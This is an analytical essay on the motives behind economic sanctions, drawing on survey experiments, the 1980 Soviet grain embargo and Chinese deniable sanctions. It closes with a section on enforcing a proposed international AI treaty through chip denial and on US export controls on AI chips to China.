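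### Which consequences people value

In *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support* (2017), Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson reported what they believed was the first survey experiment on sanctions. In January 2015 they recruited 1,738 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read three invented cases in which a foreign country had cracked down on a minority or invaded a neighbour, and the US government proposed sanctions in response.

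Each case included predictions about the sanction's effects, which the researchers varied at random. Predicted American job losses ranged from 100 to 55,000, and predicted harm to the target's economy was imperceptible, moderate or severe. The predictions also covered how much progress the sanction would make towards stopping the abuse, whether the target would offend again and, in some cases, whether other countries might be deterred. Participants then rated their support for the sanction on a nine-point scale.

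Raising job losses from 100 to 10,000 reduced support by about 0.9 points. Better results for the sanction increased it:

| Predicted consequence | Change in support | Job losses that would cancel it, up from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The target will probably or certainly not repeat the offence | +1.2 | 46,000 |
| Meaningful immediate progress, instead of imperceptible | +0.6 | 2,200 |
| Severe harm to the target, instead of imperceptible | up to +0.5 | 1,300 |
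| Other potential offenders may hold back | +0.33 | 540 |

The last column is calculated from the results of Heinrich and colleagues, who assumed that support falls by the same amount each time job losses multiply by ten. Going from 100 to 10,000 lost jobs takes two such steps, so each lowers support by 0.45 points. A gain of 0.33 points then offsets a rise from 100 lost jobs to 100 × 10^(0.33/0.45), or about 540. These estimates are rough, partly because the predictions were not equally strong. Some participants read that the sanction would "certainly" deter the target, but the strongest prediction about others was that it "could" deter them.

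Even so, the first row points to a practical reason for voters to support a sanction that is failing now. They may hope the target will behave better next time, which is the purpose Lindsay called deterrence. Because this motive is instrumental, a leader who imposes an apparently hopeless sanction to please voters may be pleasing people who think it will eventually work.

The third row is closer to what Nossal calls retribution. Participants had read separate predictions about whether the target would change its behaviour, so those who also wanted it to suffer may have wanted punishment for its own sake. But some may have doubted the predictions and assumed that a badly hurt target was more likely to give in.

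The experiment could not measure how much people value condemnation itself, because the government proposed a sanction in every case. It also measured concern for the country more than willingness to make a personal sacrifice. Ten thousand jobs is about one in 15,000 American jobs, and probably few participants feared losing their own.

### Putting a price on a sanction

In July 2022, while Germany was debating how quickly to give up Russian fuel, 2,007 German citizens took part in an experiment on how much they would pay for sanctions on Russia. They first estimated their household's monthly spending on heating, electricity and transport, which averaged slightly more than €300. They then saw six packages of sanctions and, for each one, moved a slider between €0 and €150 to show the largest monthly rise in energy costs at which they would still support it. The average was just over €30, or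 about 10 per cent of what they already spent.

Participants would pay about €6 a month more for a package that reduced oil imports from Russia by 90 per cent than for one that reduced them by 10 per cent. This is some evidence that voters give more credit for an expensive sanction than for a token one, which the voter explanation requires. But a cut nine times as large increased the amount by only about a fifth. The answers therefore look partly expressive, since someone who wanted to deprive Russia of oil money should have valued the larger cut far more, while someone who mainly wanted to take a stand might pay much the same for either.

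The economists Hart, Thesmar and Zingales surveyed 3,000 Americans about companies that stayed in Russia, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Private Sanctions* summarises the results. Sixty-six per cent said they would punish such a company if doing so cost them nothing, 53 per cent if it cost them $100, and 43 per cent if it cost them $500.

These shares give a rough minimum for the average willingness to pay. Suppose the 43 per cent would pay $500 each, the further 10 per cent would pay $100 each, and everyone else would pay nothing. The average would be 0.43 × 500 + 0.10 × 100 = $225, or more than $58 billion in total for about 260 million American adults. People promise money more readily than they pay it, and Farmer put the annual cost of all American sanctions in the late 1990s at $1 billion, so it is hard to believe that Americans would really spend $58 billion on punishing companies.

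The pattern of decline is more believable than the total. Support fell by 13 percentage points over the first $100 of cost, but by only ten more over the next $400. A large minority seems to care strongly, while others support punishment only if it is free or nearly free. One person's boycott has almost no effect on Russia, so those who would pay $500 may be acting on principle, unless they imagined many others joining them.

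### Success, cost and moral arguments

The political scientist Paul Musgrave applied a similar approach to government sanctions in a 2026 article. The article uses contingent valuation, a survey technique that economists developed to put a money value on things that aren't sold, such as clean air. Researchers describe the good and find out how many people would still want it at a given cost.

In Musgrave's 2022 experiment, people were willing to pay substantially more for sanctions with a better chance of success, but support fell substantially as the expected cost rose. The sanctions that most need explaining are expensive and unlikely to work, so both effects would reduce support for them. Musgrave also found public support for successful sanctions on Russia in a 2026 survey, but this is weak evidence of support for unsuccessful ones.

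Participants in the 2022 experiment explained their answers in their own words, and they used moral arguments less often as the cost rose. People may think less about right and wrong when they have to pay, which would seriously weaken the expressive explanation. Or a high cost may create more opponents, who naturally write about money, while the remaining supporters use moral arguments as often as before. In that case, an expensive sanction would have a smaller but still principled group behind it, much like the 43 per cent who would pay $500.

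Neither reading fits the complicity argument, in which a bigger sacrifice makes a sanction more attractive. That argument holds only if each unit of loss has a moral value above 1, and most people's answers imply a lower value. A survey that described the loss as giving up tainted profits might get a different response, because job losses and higher bills don't obviously look like the proceeds of someone else's crime.

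People's moral demands also depend on who suffers. Arı and Sonmez (2025), in *Human rights violations and public support for sanctions*, found that people preferred to punish the leaders of an abusive country and protect its population. They objected less to collective punishment if most of the population supported the abuses. A desire to do something about the offenders made punishing the leaders more appealing and reduced people's moral concern about harming the rest of the population.

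Similarly, participants in the German experiment would pay €1.48 a month more for a package that raised unemployment in Russia if it also seized Russian oligarchs' assets, but €0.80 less if it did not. They may have thought that hurting ordinary Russians alone was unfair, or that it was pointless because only the elite could change Russian policy. The gap between the two effects was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it could easily be due to chance.

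Seizing the oligarchs' assets had a much clearer effect. It added €4.74 a month to what people would pay, almost as much as the deepest cut in oil imports, and it would have cost Germany far less. If voters want to see the guilty punished, a government can often satisfy them cheaply. An embargo costs more at home and mostly hurts people who did not make the decision. Moral demand therefore explains asset freezes better than it explains embargoes.

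### Sanctions on China

Sanctions on China would cost the United States far more than sanctions on Russia, because Americans trade much more with China. In a third experiment, Musgrave asked Americans about a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The participants refused to accept any kind of economic loss to sanction China.

This result is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that voters push leaders into expensive sanctions. It concerns a very large trading partner and a serious offence, yet people do not express the willingness to pay that they did over Russia. Americans' attitude to China may be part of the reason. Kafura (2026), *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that more than half of the public supports cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. Americans may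 also have expected the economic damage to be much worse than in Russia's case, or feared a war.

A real attack on Taiwan could change people's minds, since news of an invasion affects people more than a survey's description of one. But even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, half of Americans said they would accept big price increases to sanction Russia, so the lack of a real attack does not fully explain the difference. However, Russia had already massed troops around Ukraine by then, and the crisis was in the news every day.

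Ordinary polls give a different impression of how much Americans would sacrifice over China. RealClearPolitics' *The China Price* (2026) links to a December poll in which most Americans said they would accept higher prices to reduce their country's dependence on China. The poll refers to higher prices in general, so it has the weakness already described. Reducing dependence also protects Americans, so people could accept higher prices for that and still refuse to pay anything to punish China for what it did to someone else.

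*US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's design before the results are known. The planned experiment will test how much Americans would pay for economic coercion against China and against Canada, an ally, and whether calling the policy a sanction or a tariff makes a difference.

### Mistaken beliefs and real effort

Voters respond to the cost they expect, which may be far from the true one. For *Enhancing public support for international sanctions*, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2026) surveyed 1,152 Germans and 1,117 Poles in April and May 2022. They asked how much of its gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year, each country would lose by immediately ending all imports of Russian oil, gas and coal. The average guess was 14.2 per cent in Germany and 12.2 per cent in Poland. The researchers counted guesses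 above 3 per cent in Germany and 1 per cent in Poland as overestimates.

Many of these answers must have been wild guesses. Participants who first saw recent growth figures gave estimates about half as high as those from participants who did not (9.6 against 18.7 per cent in Germany). Few people would be neutral about a policy they seriously expected to destroy a seventh of the economy, yet support for the embargo was close to the middle of a seven-point scale in Germany and about a point higher in Poland.

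Telling people the expert estimate still lowered their agreement that the embargo would cost too much, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and raised their support for it by about 0.4. Some participants also learned how much Russia was expected to lose, but this did not raise support any further. It should have if they had badly wanted Russia to suffer, so the result is some evidence against retribution as a strong motive, although Heinrich and colleagues did find a modest effect of harm to the target.

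To test whether people would act on their views, the researchers gave participants the option of searching for particular numbers on up to three pages, for no extra pay. For each page that was at least 90 per cent right, the researchers gave €0.20 to an organisation campaigning against Russian fuel imports. The German donations came to €310.20, which implies 1,551 successful pages out of a possible 3,456, or 45 per cent. Many people therefore made some effort, but those who had learned the true cost were no more willing to try and did no better than those who had not.

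This is the only one of these experiments in which people gave up anything real, a few minutes of their time. It doesn't directly test whether they would bear the cost of an embargo. Someone who decides an embargo is affordable may accept it without wanting to campaign for it, and acceptance may be all a leader needs.

Even with correct information, the public might not support a full embargo. A loss of 3 per cent of GDP would have cost Germany about €115 billion, or roughly €240 a month for each of its 41 million households. That is about eight times the €30 a month that participants in the July experiment said, on average, they would pay. The comparison is loose, because companies and the government would have borne part of the loss, and few of the packages in that experiment came close to a full embargo. But the gap is large, and participants did not actually have to pay the €30.

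### What leaders can expect from voters

Whang's formula treats the audience benefit and the sender cost as separate quantities, but if voters dislike the cost, a higher cost also reduces the audience benefit. Suppose a free sanction would give the leader an audience benefit of 12, and each unit of sender cost reduces that benefit by 0.5. The sanction in the earlier example cost 10 and needed an audience benefit of 9.5. This leader would get only 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 7, and so would do better not to impose it. The highest cost this leader would accept is about 8.3, compared with 12.5 if voters ignored the cost.

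A leader who personally bears only 2 of the national cost of 10 needs a benefit of 1.5, so a benefit of 7 is more than enough. Voters who care about the cost therefore make expensive sanctions less likely but don't rule them out. Timing also helps, because the leader can win approval when announcing the sanction, while its cost is still distant and uncertain.

In the experiment by Heinrich and colleagues, the chance of deterring other countries added less to public support than any other benefit, so a leader who imposes sanctions to build a reputation abroad should not expect much credit from voters. This reluctance among voters could make the signal to other countries stronger, because a leader who acts against voters' wishes gives up support at home. But it could also make the sanctions look temporary. A foreign government that saw support for putting sanctions first fall by ten points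 in two months, as in Dick's figures, might expect the sender to ease the sanctions soon.

Ending a sanction may not lose the leader much support either. In an experiment with 1,303 people, *Equals or Outcasts?* found that existing sanctions did not make participants meaningfully less willing to restore normal relations. The paper had predicted that Americans would see reconciliation with a sanctioned government as weakness. If the finding holds for sanctions that hurt the country imposing them, voters are unlikely to be the reason an expensive sanction stays in place for years.

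## How to tell the motives apart

A government that wants votes will seldom admit it, and one that wants to deter future offenders talks much like one that wants revenge. The way a government designs a sanction, and what it does when the sanction disappoints, are usually better evidence of its motive than its speeches. This table shows what to expect from a government with only one motive:

| | Reputation | Voters | Legislature or lobbies | Condemnation | Retribution |
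|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Foreign governments must know | Voters must know | The law is public, but favours to lobbies may not be | Public | Not needed |
| Timing | Soon after an offence or a defied threat | While the offence is in the news | When a bill passes or a trigger applies | Soon after the offence | Any time after the offence |
| Severity (sender cost) | More than an irresolute government would accept | Low or hidden | Low for organised groups | Low, unless the trade itself seems wrong | Low for the harm done to the target |
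| Exemptions | Few | Goods that voters would miss | Goods that organised groups sell or need | None for tainted trade | People who did no wrong |
| Duration | Until the target gives way | Until voters lose interest or feel the cost | Until the law changes or the president uses a waiver | Until the wrong ends | Until the target has suffered enough |
| News that the target won't give way | Continue | Continue if voters still approve | Continue unless a strong group objects | Continue | Continue if the target is suffering |

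Most rows separate the explanations poorly. A prompt, public sanction fits almost all of them. Continuing the sanction after the target has refused to give way also fits almost all of them, and counts mainly against the explanation that the government wanted only compliance.

The cost to the sender is the best test of motive because it has opposite effects on foreign reputation and support at home. A sanction is more convincing to foreign governments if an irresolute government would not accept the loss, but most voters like it less as the loss grows. Suppose two embargoes would hurt the target equally, but one costs the sender 2 and the other costs 6. A leader who wants votes picks the cheaper embargo and plays down the loss, while a leader who wants a reputation picks the more expensive one, which in the earlier example only a resolute government would accept, and makes sure that foreigners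 notice the loss. The test can mislead if voters see the cheaper embargo as a token gesture, or if the government wants to give up profits it thinks are tainted.

### The grain embargo of 1980–81

President Carter announced the grain embargo on 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan began. Congress had passed no law requiring it. He suspended sales of 17 to 18 million tons but allowed another 8 million tons that the United States had committed to supply under a grain agreement. According to GAO (1981), the auditing agency of the US Congress, the embargo's main target was Soviet livestock farming, which relied on imported feed. A major goal of Soviet planners was to produce more meat, milk and eggs.

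The government tried to protect American farmers from the loss. GAO reported that the government assumed exporters' contracts with the Soviet Union worth $2.5 billion, though it lost less than that because it could resell the grain. The government also raised price-support loans on wheat and corn to keep the suspended grain off the market, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain* (1981). GAO found that some of these measures increased the government's own costs and losses.

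The embargo still hurt farmers. In August 1980, the Christian Science Monitor's *Why grain embargoes never work* argued that American farmers, grain companies and taxpayers had paid for the policy, while the Soviet Union was merely inconvenienced. The higher loan rates meant to help farmers may even have hurt them later. Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* reports the view that these rates encouraged other countries to grow more grain, until a 1985 law reduced the rates.

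The voter explanation predicts compensation for farmers. In an election year, it moved the loss from farmers to taxpayers, most of whom would not notice it. It may also have delayed opposition to Carter, since opposition in farming states took months to appear, according to Chrontime's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, an unsigned summary. But compensation would also help a leader who wanted a reputation abroad, because an embargo looks more durable when its cost does not fall on one industry.

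Scholars disagree about what Carter wanted. Nossal cites Peggy Falkenheim both for the idea that he hoped to show leadership to voters and for the idea that he wanted to punish the Soviet Union. Robert Paarlberg thought the purpose was simply punishment. Baldwin saw the embargo as an attempt to influence several audiences, including the Soviet Union, American allies and other countries. The statements that Nossal collected from January 1980 could support several of these readings:

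- On 4 January, Carter warned that "aggression unopposed is a contagious disease", which suggests deterrence.
- On 6 January, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, said the government had set no date for ending the sanctions and wanted the Soviet Union to incur some cost. This suggests retribution.
- On 11 January, Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said the Soviet Union would pay a heavy price as long as its troops stayed, which suggests an attempt to make them leave.
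- On 20 January, Carter told the US Olympic Committee that the Soviet Union could not trample on a country and still "do business as usual" with the world. This suggests a refusal to be complicit, although the United States was still selling it 8 million tons of grain.

Nossal gives most weight to retribution, partly because Carter soon turned to a threat of force to deter further Soviet expansion. But Carter made that threat in his State of the Union address on 23 January, almost three weeks after he announced the embargo, so it reveals little about what he first wanted from the embargo. His diary entry for 3 January is better evidence because it had no immediate audience. He wrote that unless the Soviet leaders found the invasion counter-productive, the United States would face more invasions or subversion. He therefore seems to have had an instrumental motive, to deter the Soviet Union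 through sanctions.

Evidence that Carter wanted a wider reputation for punishing invaders is thinner. Nossal found nothing in officials' public statements to suggest that they hoped to deter other countries, and Carter had responded inconsistently to invasions by Vietnam, China and Tanzania in 1979. But Nossal quotes one statement that does suggest such a hope, in which Donald McHenry, the American representative at the United Nations, told the Security Council that no state would be safe from a larger neighbour if the world appeared to condone the invasion.

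The embargo soon stopped doing much damage. GAO's *Monitoring Difficult Shortfall Substantially Offset* reported an official estimate that the Soviet Union would import as much grain in 1980–81 as it could handle. A poor harvest, rather than the embargo, would then explain any fall in meat consumption. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* disagreed in April 1981, noting that average slaughter weights had fallen by 5 per cent for cattle and 8 per cent for hogs. But those figures compare 1980 with 1978, before the embargo, and the bad harvest would also have reduced the supply of feed.

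Carter nevertheless kept the embargo through the November election, which he lost. A leader who cared only about farmers' votes would probably have dropped it, although other voters might have seen that as weakness. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Foreign governments could conclude that one American president would accept a loss for more than a year to punish an invasion, but that the next might not.

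No single motive explains all of this. Carter seems to have wanted both to punish the Soviet Union and to discourage it from going further. Electoral worries probably had more influence on how he protected farmers than on whether he acted, because a leader who only wanted credit from voters could have chosen a sanction that did not hurt farmers.

### Adversaries and allies

Drezner statistically compared explanations across many sanctions. One was his own theory that expecting future disputes makes senders keener to impose sanctions and targets slower to yield.

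Suppose a sanction costs the target 12 and giving in costs it 5. If the target expects no further disputes, it gives in. If it expects many, and a concession now would lose it another 10 by weakening its position in them, giving in costs 15 and it holds out. Drezner's predictions depend on how many future disputes the two sides expect and on how much more the target loses than the sender:

| | Few future disputes expected | Many future disputes expected |
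|---|---|---|
| Target loses much more than sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Losses are closer | No sanctions | Minor concessions |

The grain embargo fits the bottom right-hand corner quite well. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries, the United States accepted a real loss, and the Soviet Union did not withdraw from Afghanistan.

Drezner compared this theory with two rivals, domestic politics and signalling. If domestic politics drives sanctions, democracies should impose more of them, because their leaders need voters' approval. Governments should also use them more against distant countries, where military force is harder to use. If sanctions work as signals, those that cost the sender more should win more concessions. Drezner concludes that both rivals explain fewer cases than expected conflict does, and that domestic politics and signalling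 have much smaller effects than their supporters believe. Many successful sanctions cost the sender little and involved no partners or visible threat of force, which counts against the signalling theory.

These tests provide only weak evidence about motives. Whether a sender is a democracy is a crude measure of pressure from voters, who may not notice most sanctions. Domestic effects may also offset each other, as Drezner himself notes. United support at home makes a sender less likely to change course, but a leader who imposes a sanction despite opposition may show more resolve. Both effects could be strong in particular cases and still disappear in an average.

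The signalling test, like Whang and Kim's, covers only the current target, not later offenders. Voters may like to see their leader punish an old enemy, so domestic politics could produce part of the pattern that Drezner attributes to expected conflict.

### Whether partners are for show

Coalitions offer another way to separate the motives. A leader who wants approval might seek partners because voters like international backing, while one who wants the sanction to work needs them to keep other countries from taking over the lost trade. Walentek modelled and tested both possibilities in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*.

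In the instrumental model, two countries each decide whether to sanction a third. A country gains b if the other one imposes the sanction and loses c if it does so itself:

- If both impose it, each gets b − c.
- If only one does, that country gets −c and the other gets b.
- If neither does, both get 0.

If b is 10 and c is 6, each country gains 4 when both impose the sanction and nothing when neither does. But whatever the other does, a country is 6 better off if it keeps trading, so in a single encounter neither imposes the sanction.

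The result can change if the countries expect to meet again. If w is the chance of another encounter after each one, and a country that lets its partner down gets no cooperation afterwards, then cooperating is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, while letting the partner down is worth b once. Cooperating is worthwhile if w is at least c/b, which is 0.6 in this example. Reputation works the same way. If q is the chance that a potential partner knows how a country behaved towards others, cooperating is worthwhile if q is at least c/b.

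Walentek tested this model on 145 sanctions threatened or imposed through an international organisation between 1945 and 2005. The leading sender had partners in 102 of them. Senders that had shown strong commitment to their last few sanctions were likely to find partners regardless of how long they had belonged to the organisation. Those with a weaker record found partners more easily the longer they had been members. This suggests that governments notice each other's records on sanctions. But this is a reputation for being a reliable partner, which may differ from a reputation for punishing offenders.

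To test the symbolic model, Walentek compared 196 American cases with presidents' approval ratings from 1948 to 1999. The president imposed a sanction in half of the cases and only threatened one in the other half. When the United States acted alone, the change in approval over the next three months was about 2 percentage points more favorable after an imposed sanction than after an unfulfilled threat. Acting with partners brought no clear extra gain, so Walentek concludes that leaders must want partners for some other reason. That is plausible, but the comparison is very imprecise because only ten of the unfulfilled threats involved partners.

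The 2-point gap is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that voters reward a president who acts or that they punish one who makes an empty threat. Walentek reports a penalty of 4 to 5 points for empty threats made alone, but this figure is the regression's constant, the change it predicts when every other variable is zero. Before Walentek controlled for the economy and the president in office, the constant was only −0.6 and could have been due to chance. The larger figure may therefore reflect one president's fortunes more than voters' dislike of empty threats.

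### Sanctions a government denies

Sanctions that the sender denies imposing are hard to explain by motives that depend on publicity. *Just Do It* lists 31 Chinese sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2023. In 27 of them, China disrupted trade or finance without officially calling it a sanction. The other four were open threats against American companies that sold weapons to Taiwan, and China did not carry them out.

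When the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan spiritual leader, visited Mongolia in 2002, China severely restricted traffic across the border for two days and blamed "technical issues". After the French president met the Dalai Lama in 2008, China delayed orders for Airbus aircraft from France and blamed the economic climate. Meanwhile it bought more Airbus aircraft from Germany.

*Just Do It* gives two reasons for this behaviour. The first is legal. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit many such restrictions unless a government can plausibly say that they protect its essential security. China can say this about sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan, but hardly about sanctions over a meeting with the Dalai Lama. Denying the sanction makes it harder for the target to bring a case or justify retaliation. The second is that actions show more resolve than words, so a government that can't threaten a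 sanction openly has to impose it.

Other governments can recognize a sanction even if the government imposing it denies it. If a country's border with China closes during a visit that China has condemned, that country's government and others can guess why. The voter explanation fits these sanctions poorly, because a leader can't easily take credit for something the government denies. The reputation explanation fits better, since other governments can learn which acts China punishes. But these sanctions are probably weak evidence of resolve. China can end them quietly, so it has not committed itself to keeping them, and buying aircraft from Germany instead of France probably cost it little.

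Retribution could also be a motive, because the target suffers whether or not China admits responsibility. By contrast, China's sanctions on Ted Cruz condemned him publicly without doing him material harm. China seems to use some sanctions to hurt and others to condemn. Most governments try to do both with one measure, which makes their motives harder to separate.

Researchers have to infer which of China's unexplained trade restrictions were sanctions, so their evidence may include some coincidences and miss sanctions that nobody connected with a dispute.

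### When voters applaud

A leader can want both votes at home and a reputation abroad, but success with one audience can make a sanction less convincing to the other. Suppose observers think a government has a 50 per cent chance of being resolute, and that resolute governments impose a sanction 90 per cent of the time and irresolute ones 20 per cent. After seeing a sanction, observers should raise their estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82 per cent. If voters reward sanctions so strongly that irresolute governments impose them 70 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 56 per cent.

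However, as with sanctions required by law, a country thinking of breaking a rule may care only about whether it will be punished. The same figures give the chance it should expect:

| | Voters indifferent | Voters reward sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the sender is resolute, after one sanction | 82% | 56% |
| Expected chance of a sanction, before seeing one | 55% | 80% |
| Expected chance of a sanction, after seeing one | 77% | 81% |

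When voters reward sanctions, a sanction is a worse signal of resolve, but future punishment is slightly more likely (81 per cent, against 77 when voters are indifferent). One sanction raises the expected chance of another by 22 percentage points when voters are indifferent, but by only about one point when they reward sanctions, because observers already expected punishment. A leader whose voters reward sanctions therefore has less reason to accept a large loss for the sake of reputation.

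This calculation assumes that voters will also reward the next sanction, but they may not if it costs them more. Audience costs, the political penalties for backing down from a public threat, can make a threat credible even if voters wouldn't reward the sanction, because they give even an irresolute president a reason to carry it out. Voters can therefore make a threat more credible while making a sanction weaker evidence of a leader's resolve.

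Voters themselves may also care about their country's reputation. In September 2022, Liou surveyed 2,204 Americans about a possible sanction on an unnamed country that was violating human rights. Some read that the United Nations had condemned police violence and torture there and called for economic pressure. Support for sanctions was 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who read this than among those who did not. A similar message from Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, had a less certain effect.

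Participants also rated how well different reasons explained their answers. Concern that inaction would damage the reputation and image of the United States accounted for about 20 per cent of the UN message's effect and 16 per cent of the Human Rights Watch message's effect. Fear of the country, empathy with its people and moral duty did not account for a statistically significant share of either effect. Moral duty came close for the Human Rights Watch message, with an estimated share of 19 per cent, so the experiment does not show that reputation mattered more than morality.

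The question also combined reputation with image. Someone who agreed that inaction would harm both might want other governments to fear American punishment or to see the United States as a decent country. Only the first matches the reputation motive. A sanction that does little harm at home may satisfy the second, so voters who care about their country's image will not necessarily accept one that does a lot.

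## What would drive enforcement of an AI agreement

If a state broke an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), other governments would have to decide how much they were willing to lose to punish it. They have not faced that choice, because they have not yet adopted a treaty that halts or caps the most advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from treaty proposals and from American limits on selling AI chips to China.

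### Penalties in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty for this purpose, with the United States and China in the lead.

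Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. To make cheating harder, it would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

A member that suspected another of cheating would follow these steps:

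1. It notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, it asks for help from an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, "call for sanctions" or recommend protective actions.

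Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first try milder measures such as restrictions on trade and assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists sanctions among the steps states might take.

The council could call for sanctions, but the draft does not oblige anyone to impose them. Each government would still choose whether to act and how much loss to accept, so all the motives discussed so far could matter. Inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the council agrees by consensus, so if one of the two leading powers were the suspect, it could presumably block an inspection of its own territory.

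*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues the opposite, that a superintelligence treaty would rarely need enforcing. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the others do. In Walentek's model of sanctions partners, a country gained 4 by cooperating and 10 by letting its partner down. In a trust dilemma, the 10 might be 2, because racing risks war or losing control of the AI. A country would then race only if it feared that others were racing, and good inspections would do more than punishment to prevent this.

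This works only if leaders believe racing is that dangerous. Scher and colleagues keep force as an option partly to deal with leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. They also suggest sanctions could push reluctant countries to join. A government that signed under pressure is probably less likely to share the belief that makes enforcement unnecessary.

### When withholding chips is enough

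Most sanctions achieve little if they fail to change the target's mind. Sanctions on an AI project could delay it even then by cutting off its supply of chips, because it needs thousands of them and only a few countries can make them. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain even countries that never joined the treaty.

An invented example shows what denial might be worth. Suppose a violator needs 100,000 chips running for a year to complete a banned training run, and it owns 20,000 and plans to buy the rest. Each year of delay is worth 3 to the sender, in the same units as before.

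| Violator's situation | Time to finish | Delay | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all the chips it wants | 1 year | None | 0 |
| Gets no more chips | 5 years | 4 years | 12 |
| Smuggles in 20,000 chips | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 |
| Gets no more chips, but waits two years for better methods | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 4.7 |
| Already owns 100,000 chips | 1 year | None | 0 |

The sanction in the earlier example needed another 9.5 to be worthwhile. Denial provides this if the violator gets no more chips and has to use today's methods, regardless of what foreign governments or voters think. Smuggling removes most of the gain. So does waiting, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That is one reason their treaty restricts research as well as chips.

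Denying chips works best as a standing policy, because a government that starts withholding them after a breach may be too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with enough chips might break out quickly.

### Chip controls on China

The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips. The policy shows who pushes for these restrictions, who pays for them and who gets exemptions. It isn't treaty enforcement, though, since China has not broken an agreement by building AI.

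The policy's stated aims are almost entirely to deny China technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), successive administrations wanted to keep advanced chips from China and slow its progress in computing and AI, including for military use. In 2022, the Biden administration put export controls on certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed versions for China that fell just below the limits, and in 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover some of them. The government also exempted some foreign-owned factories in China and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

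President Trump's second administration at first required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had modified for China, but in August 2025 it approved sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. It had also dropped licence requirements for chip-design software in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. A target can evidently negotiate relief from part of a sanction if it supplies something the sender needs.

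In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, this time for a 25 per cent charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), officials had previously refused such licences by default, but from January 2026 they considered each application on its merits. The charge may be illegal, because the law on export controls forbids fees connected with licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

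Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument to senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), saying that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Chinese companies came to depend on American chips, the United States would also have more to withhold later, so selling chips now isn't necessarily a retreat from denying them to China.

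Selling permission is harder to reconcile with the other motives. A government that thought the trade was immoral would not take a quarter of the money, and one that wanted a reputation for firmness would not show others that its rules could be bought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* judged that reopening H200 sales while Congress was considering tighter limits on remote access to chips sent mixed signals.

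### Who paid and who pushed back

Chipmakers bore most of the visible cost and gained little from the approval of H200 sales to China. Two months after the approval, Nvidia had sold none of these chips there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November.

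Congress resisted the loosening. Within weeks of Trump's decision, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The bill would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries. The committee approved it 42–2 in January, according to *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by the company Introl. In March the committee voted 42–0 for a bill to track the location of advanced chips.

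In July lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Industry groups lobbied hard to keep the measures out. In a September letter, they argued that even the impression of more government control would make foreign customers distrust American products (quoted in Roll Call 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). The AI company Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. The Dutch government also objected, on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

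A scandal then drew much more attention to the subject. Huang resigned in November after allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. He soon returned. In *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), Reuters expected the affair to help the chip bills, though the committee votes came months earlier, so it cannot have caused them.

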